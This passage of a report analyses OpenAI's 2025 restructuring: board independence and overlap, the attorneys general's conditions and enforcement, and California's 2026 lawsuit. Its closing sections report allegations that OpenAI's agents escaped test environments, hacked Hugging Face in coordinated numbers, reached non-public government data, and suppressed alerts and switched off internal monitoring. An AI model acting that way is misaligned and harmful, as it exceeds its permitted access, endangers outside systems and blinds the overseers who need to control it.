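OpenAI has publicly responded to concerns about Taylor and D'Angelo mainly by calling them independent. The page on its structure names seven "independent directors" of the nonprofit, including both men and leaving out only Altman. It does not discuss their other companies or explain what standard OpenAI used. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy either, so outsiders cannot check how the policy applies to a case like Cerebras.

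#### Who decides which directors are independent

Under paragraph 15, a director is independent if OpenAI Group's board determines that the director has no compromising interest. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain objected to letting the board judge its own members and feared that the board would read the standard too narrowly. The objection is a good one, but giving the decision to the nonprofit's board would not help much, because almost all the same people would make it.

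Whether a majority of the company's directors are independent depends on the standard used. The table lists six of the nine directors who were on the board in autumn 2026. If all six directors' ties were disqualifying, only Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann would count as independent, two short of a majority. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" for roughly this reason, while accepting that it passed on a narrow definition.

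A middle position seems more reasonable. OpenAI is one of many suppliers to a large bank, and Vélez and Vince probably have much less at stake in its decisions than the head of a company that resells its models. If those two count as independent, OpenAI has a bare majority of five independent directors out of nine, without counting Taylor, D'Angelo or Ogunlesi. At closing, it needed at least one of those three for a majority of its seven directors. The July 2026 appointments may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to comply with paragraph 15, although critics presented them as a new source of conflicts.

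Whitmer suspected that the attorneys general had treated directors' interests as an ordinary matter of corporate governance. Companies usually ask directors to disclose their conflicts and, if necessary, to stay out of a particular vote. He did not think this was enough for OpenAI, but he saw that the phrase about compromised judgment went further than a ban on employees. He thought it gave the states a way to demand more independence later.

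Wiblin thought some directors' outside interests were large enough that they perhaps should not have voted on the restructuring, which could greatly affect their other businesses. He knew of nobody who had stepped aside. Whitmer replied that the public did not know whether anyone had.

Even a director with no outside investments would help govern a charity with an enormous financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Not For Private Gain warned that the nonprofit's warrant, which pays out only after a steep rise in the share price, would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution and might bias the safety committee's decisions about releases. The temptation is weaker than a personal one because the money would go to charity, but it may also be harder to resist because a director could reason that a faster release would pay for more medical research.

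### Why the same people sit on both boards

When the restructuring closed, all of the nonprofit's eight directors except Kolter also became directors of the company. OpenAI wrote that it had arranged the boards this way so that the mission and commercial success would "advance together" and "to avoid fragmented governance".

Overlapping boards have some advantages, and Whitmer noted that they are common among companies in the same group. Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing and can act without first persuading a separate board. He said that if the company's managers resisted them on safety, such directors could reply, "I'm wearing my nonprofit hat right now", and insist. With two separate boards, the nonprofit's directors might learn about a problem late or spend months arguing about it with the company's directors.

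The comparison with other corporate groups is limited, however. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary usually have the same interests, but stockholders other than the nonprofit held 74% of OpenAI Group's equity at closing, and many of them bought shares to make money. Directors who sit on both boards owe duties to a charity on one and must consider those investors on the other.

A proposal to give the US government shares in AI companies shows how the two roles can conflict. OpenAI suggested that several companies each hand over a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain reported that, by September 2026, OpenAI had not made clear whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, possibly including the nonprofit's. At the March 2026 valuation, a 5% stake was worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI Group issued new shares for nothing, every stockholder would lose 5% of its holding's value, which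 for the nonprofit would be about $9.5 billion. If the nonprofit gave up its own shares, it alone would bear the whole $43 billion loss.

The other stockholders would prefer the nonprofit to pay. The nonprofit's directors should refuse unless they can show that paying serves the mission, but most of them are also directors of the company, and in that role they have to consider the other stockholders' interests. There is no sign that OpenAI has chosen to use the nonprofit's shares, but if it did, the nonprofit would need somebody to argue its side.

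Smaller versions of the conflict have already come up. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, an organisation that helps American workers adapt to AI. According to Not For Private Gain, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the nonprofit saved the company money by spending funds it could have used elsewhere.

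#### Training for directors with two roles

The states' remedy for conflicting duties is paragraph 21 of the memorandum, which requires everyone who sits on both boards to take yearly training on their duties in each role. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers who specialise in corporate and nonprofit governance.

Training can help a director who sits on both boards notice which role he is in, but it cannot give him a reason to oppose in one role what he supported in the other. One of the teachers also works for the company that the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. The paragraph is a little confusing, too, about what the directors should learn. The stated aim is to ensure "that their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is right for the nonprofit's board and for safety decisions, but on other matters the company's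 directors must also weigh stockholders' interests.

Not For Private Gain presumed that the training had taken place, though OpenAI had not publicly confirmed it. The group also asked whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyer. Separate legal advice might help the directors more than training, because a lawyer whose only client was the charity could warn them when a decision favoured the company.

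#### The critics' answer

Critics think that avoiding fragmented governance defeats the purpose of having two boards. Not For Private Gain, which had warned about directors loyal mainly to the company, argued that even conscientious and well-informed directors would find it hard to consistently keep the two roles apart, but it did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that having shared directors "does not speak to independent decision-making."

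Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was the most critical. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values" on the business, and he compared it to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests. His comments appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, an Associated Press report from the day the restructuring closed.

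"Ever" is too strong, because the nonprofit's board imposed its judgment on the business when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Weissman could fairly answer that the attempt failed within days and that most of those directors lost their seats as a result. The two delays that Kolter described under oath in May 2026 are better evidence against Weissman's claim, since they show that the safety committee has influenced releases and that the company accepted it. On matters other than safety, nobody has produced a public example since 2023 of the nonprofit making the company do something it did not want to do. The nonprofit might have done so in private, but two nearly identical boards would rarely disagree openly.

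Whitmer would have preferred roughly the opposite, with about two people on both boards and the other directors serving on only one. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, EyesOnOpenAI wanted a fully independent nonprofit in 2025, with a transparently chosen board and the authority to monitor OpenAI's commercial operations. Either plan would have put directors on the nonprofit's board who had no part in the decisions they were reviewing. Those directors would also have known less about the company, so they would have needed staff and a firm right to information.

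### The appointments of 2026

The attorneys general asked that two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board, the chair of the safety committee from the start and one more within a year. They did not require the two boards to be mostly separate.

OpenAI's first new directors did not help it meet this condition. The OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that Vélez and Vince would join both boards. Vélez founded Nubank, which has more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer, before joining BNY. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Quartz (2026) connected the appointments with OpenAI's preparations for a possible stock market listing. Two heads of large financial companies are an obvious choice for that purpose. Neither man's announced background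 includes work on AI safety.

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board but not to the company's. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The table shows how the overlap between the two boards changed.

| Date | Nonprofit's directors | Company's directors | Directors on the nonprofit's board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
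| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter and Christiano |

Every director of the company is also a director of the nonprofit. The share of the nonprofit's directors who sit on both boards rose from 88% to 90% in July and then fell to 82%.

Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarised as at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Paragraph 14 of California's memorandum is worded slightly differently, and calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant a director as of October 2025, one of the existing directors had to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI seemed to expect this, because its page promised that a second director would "transition" to serving the nonprofit exclusively. But "current"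 could also mean anyone on the board when the year ended, and even the report card accepted that Christiano met the requirement.

The report card still criticized OpenAI for doing the "bare minimum" at the last minute, and suggested the appointment might be a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced the appointment on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, which is not especially late. The attack may well have influenced the choice, but Christiano has the expertise OpenAI's critics had asked for. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had urged the nonprofit to find a new independent director suited to overseeing safety. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests.

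He also remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his connection with OpenAI but does not restrict what he can do for the nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and wrote that its governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. That view is in tension with its argument for having the two boards share directors.

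Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who don't also sit on the company's board. To replace a company director, for example, they would need four of the other nine to vote with them, if all eleven vote and a simple majority decides. On the safety committee, which appears to have five members, they would need only one of the other three.

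## Who can enforce the commitments

If the nine directors who sit on both boards let one of the October 2025 conditions lapse, someone outside OpenAI would have to find out and go to court to enforce it. Taylor and Altman did not say in May 2025 who could do that.

### The objection in May 2025

Not For Private Gain argued in its May letter that turning the business into a PBC would remove it from the oversight of Bonta and Jennings, whose authority over charities does not extend to a PBC's own directors.

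Members of the public could not enforce the commitments. Under section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation law, a PBC's directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the company's public benefit. A hospital, for example, could not sue the directors for neglecting humanity in general, though it could sue OpenAI Group over an attack on the hospital's own computers.

Only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Most of them bought their shares to make money, and the critics knew of no stockholder who had won such a suit. By default, OpenAI's promise to pursue its mission would have depended on investors with little reason to enforce it.

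### From the May statement to the October terms

Jennings's office spent the months after the May statement reviewing the new plan and, by the Delaware Department of Justice's account, making sure the nonprofit's interests were well represented. California Attorney General Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The talks were private. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction only on 10 and 13 October, two weeks before the date of the California memorandum, so the two sides had probably settled most of the terms before the notice.

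Some of those terms cover subjects that Taylor and Altman had not raised in May. Paragraph 12 of the memorandum, for example, commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had alleged in an August 2025 lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him on how to kill himself, LAist reported.

Bonta also obtained a promise that the nonprofit and the company would keep their headquarters in California, unless the directors' legal duties or the mission required otherwise. According to the memorandum's opening paragraphs, OpenAI accounts for thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. So while Bonta was responsible for supervising the charity, he also had an economic reason to want a settlement that kept it in the state.

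### The memorandum and the statement

The California Attorney General's memorandum works much like a contract. An official from Bonta's office and a lawyer for the nonprofit signed it, and its list of conditions begins "It is therefore agreed". The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

But the memorandum is not a court order, so Bonta could not ask a judge to punish a breach as contempt of court. He would have to bring a case, prove the breach and ask for an order to comply. The memorandum sets no fines. It applies only to the two parties, so the San Francisco Foundation or Not For Private Gain could not expect to enforce it. A later attorney general could agree to end it, or leave it in place and never enforce it.

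OpenAI Group is not one of the memorandum's two parties, although many of the conditions concern its conduct. Its certificate of incorporation is dated the day after the memorandum. If the company failed to publish a required report, Bonta's clearest claim would be against the nonprofit for not making the company publish it. The nonprofit could hardly argue that it lacked the power to do so, since it can replace the company's directors.

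The memorandum calls its conditions "Representations", which usually means statements of fact. OpenAI might therefore argue, though weakly, that it only had to describe its plans truthfully in October 2025 and could change them later. But a condition to report "at least annually" makes sense only as a continuing promise, and the memorandum would not need termination rules if it only described a finished transaction.

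Unlike California's memorandum, Delaware's document is a Statement of No Objection, a conditional decision by Jennings's office. LAist described both documents as signed agreements, and their contents are very similar. Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement and its later compliance review match each of Delaware's first 19 paragraphs to a paragraph in the California memorandum. California has two conditions that Delaware lacks, the promise about headquarters and one about using charitable assets in California. The rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission is almost identical in both, except that California applies it to the company's "Board" and Delaware to its "directors".

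If OpenAI broke a condition, Jennings could argue that her decision not to object no longer stood. But a judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring, because it closed on the day she announced that decision and investors have since bought tens of billions of dollars of shares. Jennings would do better to rely on the power she already had over the directors of a Delaware charity, and cite the broken condition as evidence that they had neglected their duties. Delaware law governs those duties, so she would have an advantage over Bonta in a dispute about them. Two days after the restructuring closed, the *Financial Times* quoted her as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

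Both officials also have indirect authority over the company. Not For Private Gain argued that they could intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove a company director who was undermining the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. This indirect authority is narrower than their authority over the LLC. The group still thought oversight might increase in practice, because the offices now had specific terms to check and a schedule of meetings and reports.

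### Notice, experts, meetings and reports

Paragraph 19 of the California memorandum requires the nonprofit to give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the company's certificate
- an amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights
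- a move of either headquarters out of California

Delaware requires notice of the first three. OpenAI's notice must contain all the material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. The office has no veto, so to block the transaction it would have to understand it, decide whether to oppose it and persuade a judge to stop it, all within those 21 days.

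The list is also shorter than the list of actions that need the nonprofit's approval. For example, the nonprofit could let the company rewrite its governance guidelines without telling California first. The notice list also does not mention the nonprofit voluntarily giving up its Class N shares. That would presumably be a change of control, but the memorandum does not define the term, and OpenAI could dispute it.

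Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to review transactions that require notice and bill the nonprofit for them. This helps because reviewing a merger involving a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would strain most state offices. The right covers only those transactions, so the attorney general could not use it to bill the nonprofit for a computer security expert to study the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit pays even if the company proposed the transaction.

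#### Meetings

Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's office twice a year. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available four times a year, or more often if necessary. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with the office beforehand and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission."

The memorandum does not guarantee Bonta's office regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members can halt a release, though the office can still ask to see them. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain presumed that the meetings the memorandum does require were taking place, but found nothing public about how often they happened or what people discussed.

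The group had also wanted the states to make the committee record its reasons for important decisions, such as approving a model. The memorandum does not require this, so if Bonta suspected that the committee had approved a model because of its expected revenue, he might have to rely on what the members remembered.

#### Yearly reports

The attorneys general require OpenAI Group to publish reports "at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission." Delaware law only requires PBCs to send their stockholders a statement at least every two years, and they don't have to publish it. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) incorrectly states that every PBC must publish a yearly report.

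The same article makes the stronger point that the company's board decides what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum lists no topics and requires no outside auditor. A report could describe new medical research and wider access to ChatGPT, leave out every intervention by the safety committee, and arguably still meet the condition. The condition even seems to be worded as if there will be progress to demonstrate.

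Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September. The group suggested eight topics, most of them about oversight, including whether the safety committee's contractual rights would still apply after a stock market listing. It also asked for figures on the committee's staff and funding, so readers could compare them from year to year.

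### What the states and the public were told

Bonta's promise not to object depended on information OpenAI gave his office. Paragraph 28 of the memorandum states that the office was "expressly and solely relying" on that information, which OpenAI asserted was accurate. Under paragraph 22, the promise also required that OpenAI had left out no material facts and that no material change had made the information out of date.

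This protects the state if OpenAI misled it. Bonta could argue that his promise no longer bound him, and he reserved all his other rights. But he had to take much on trust, and a fact that OpenAI withheld would help him only if somebody later discovered it. EyesOnOpenAI has asked him to investigate whether OpenAI withheld details of its Cerebras contract. Paragraph 22 could apply if talks were well advanced when he signed and the directors' stakes were material, but probably not if serious negotiations began afterwards.

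The public knows less than the attorneys general do. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the financial terms of the warrant and any documents defining the committee's powers. The table shows what happened to the main unpublished documents.

| Document | What it would show | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's warrant | How many shares it covers and at what price | A 2026 tax filing apparently gave a value, but OpenAI had not published the terms by November 2025 |
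| The board's consent of September 2024 | The full authority of the safety committee | Unpublished in September 2026, apart from one line quoted in the memorandum |
| The contract on the committee's approval right | Which company decisions need its approval | Unpublished in September 2026; California is entitled to a copy |
| The support and services agreement | What staff and technology the nonprofit can demand | Unpublished in September 2026 |

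OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some security details private, but it could redact them before publishing the documents. Without the documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has failed to use a power or never had it. Public pressure helped change OpenAI's plan in May 2025, and critics can apply it more effectively when they know what OpenAI has agreed to do.

A stock market listing might reveal more than the memorandum has. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States generally have to file their important contracts, and the warrant is a large claim on OpenAI Group's equity. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its own confidential filing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Anthropic's filing was public by November, and OpenAI would also have to make its filing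 public before it could sell shares.

### Suits by stockholders

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue over how a PBC balances profit and the public benefit. While the company is private, the people suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. Once its shares trade on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

At the March 2026 valuation, 2% of OpenAI Group is worth about $17 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft own more than that, and so does SoftBank, which completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to The Conversation. Employees could combine their shares to reach 2%, but they would need a very large group. After a listing, one former employee with $2 million in shares could meet the threshold.

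None of the large shareholders looks likely to sue to enforce the mission. The nonprofit could, but most of the people deciding whether to sue would be the same directors it was suing. It could also replace those directors without going to court. Microsoft and SoftBank invested to earn a return, so they are more likely to complain that the directors give the mission too much weight.

Suppose a former employee did sue after a listing, claiming that OpenAI Group had raised its prices so far that poorer countries lost access to its best models. The case would probably go like this:

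1. The employee would show that she met the ownership threshold. If she sued on the company's behalf, she would usually also have to own shares when the directors made the decision.
2. In a suit on the company's behalf, she would have to ask the board to bring the claim itself, or convince the judge that asking would be pointless.
3. She would have to prove that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person could have approved the decision.
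4. If she won, she might get an order to reconsider but no money. The statute shields directors without a conflict from most claims that a failure to balance was disloyal or in bad faith, and companies commonly protect their directors from paying damages for lesser failings.

The third step would be the hardest, because a board that had discussed access for an hour and decided that OpenAI needed the revenue for research would probably win. The fourth step gives lawyers little reason to take the case for a share of the damages.

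A suit about safety might be easier to win, because the company's certificate forbids directors to consider stockholders' returns when deciding safety questions. If a board paper recommended releasing a risky model to lift the share price, the employee could point to a rule the directors had broken. She could also argue that the 2% threshold did not apply because she was enforcing the certificate, not the statutory balancing requirement, though this argument appears to be untested. She would also need to obtain the board paper, and companies do not readily give such papers to stockholders.

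Investors who want to sue for the opposite reason also face obstacles. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors generally have to seek the best price for stockholders, a rule from a 1986 case involving Revlon. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reported that some people at OpenAI thought becoming a PBC would provide a "safe harbor" from a hostile buyer. The PBC's balancing duty gives directors room to refuse a high bid, which may protect the mission, but it also makes it harder for anyone to sue them successfully.

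If OpenAI went public, it would gain another enforcer, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can act against companies that mislead investors. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The commission could punish OpenAI for hiding a conflict of interest from investors, but it would not normally decide whether the directors had served humanity.

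### The investigations of autumn 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the first public occasion for both attorneys general to act against OpenAI since the restructuring. Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026 and a subpoena on September 30. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and explaining the steps it had taken.

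Delaware's Department of Justice had also served an investigative subpoena by 2 November, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Within about a year of accepting the restructuring, both offices were using compulsory powers to find out what had happened inside OpenAI.

This is a little surprising in California's case, because the memorandum already required OpenAI to meet regularly with the Attorney General's office and give it timely information. But a promise to provide information "about its operations" leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide what to include, whereas a subpoena can demand particular documents. In a later complaint, the California Attorney General accused OpenAI of answering the office's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

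### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 others the state may name later. The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum for disputes, but the state did not present it as a dispute under the memorandum.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant monitoring, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe tests endanger anyone with a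 computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the tests' value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The state describes the Hugging Face hack as one incident among many. It alleges that OpenAI's models also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. It cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

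#### Why the memorandum is in the background

The complaint's introduction does not mention the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee or the duty to consider only the mission. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for Bonta, is not among the lawyers listed on the complaint's first page. The state could have brought both claims against a company that had always been an ordinary business with no charitable mission.

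There are good practical reasons for this. To show that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule, Bonta would have to prove what the company's directors considered, but employees seem to have made the important decisions before the attack. A claim about misleading statements can start from what OpenAI told the public. A nuisance claim concerns the danger OpenAI created and doesn't depend on what its directors considered.

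The consumer law also offers remedies that the memorandum lacks. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct the state proves. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would be more specific than anything in the memorandum, and a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying it.

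California also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted only 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for either. But California courts can count violations by the number of people misled, and a million misled users would mean $2.5 billion. Part of that could come from the nonprofit, whose property Bonta is supposed to protect. Suing the nonprofit makes sense because it controls the company, but a large penalty against it would take money from the charity's beneficiaries.

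Another possible route was SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer does not follow its own published safety framework. Not For Private Gain noted that in May 2026 OpenAI had written a separate framework for this law that mostly covers models released outside the company. The attack happened during internal testing, so SB 53 may have been harder to use.

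The memorandum reserves the attorney general's other rights, so Bonta can pursue this lawsuit under consumer law now and still enforce the October conditions later. Documents from the case might help him do so, for example if they showed that managers had kept the early escapes from the safety committee. So far, though, in the most serious safety dispute since the restructuring, California has relied mainly on laws that applied to OpenAI before it promised anything about nonprofit control, rather than on the memorandum.

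Private critics have taken a similar route. On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Whitmer is one of their lawyers. The organisations cannot enforce the memorandum, but California's consumer law lets people and organisations sue if they have lost money or property through an unfair practice. They are suing both OpenAI entities, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their argument, that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent harm from its AI, depends little on OpenAI's charitable structure.

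#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to cooperate.

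He is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Not For Private Gain reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organisations' systems, though it considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. OpenAI's was the only case in which large numbers of agents coordinated. The incidents at other companies also do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

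Pusateri and Bonta disagree most directly about openness. OpenAI published more about the Hugging Face attack than companies usually reveal about a security failure. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta complained that his office also needed the records of all the other incidents and that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about them. Both accounts could be true. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.
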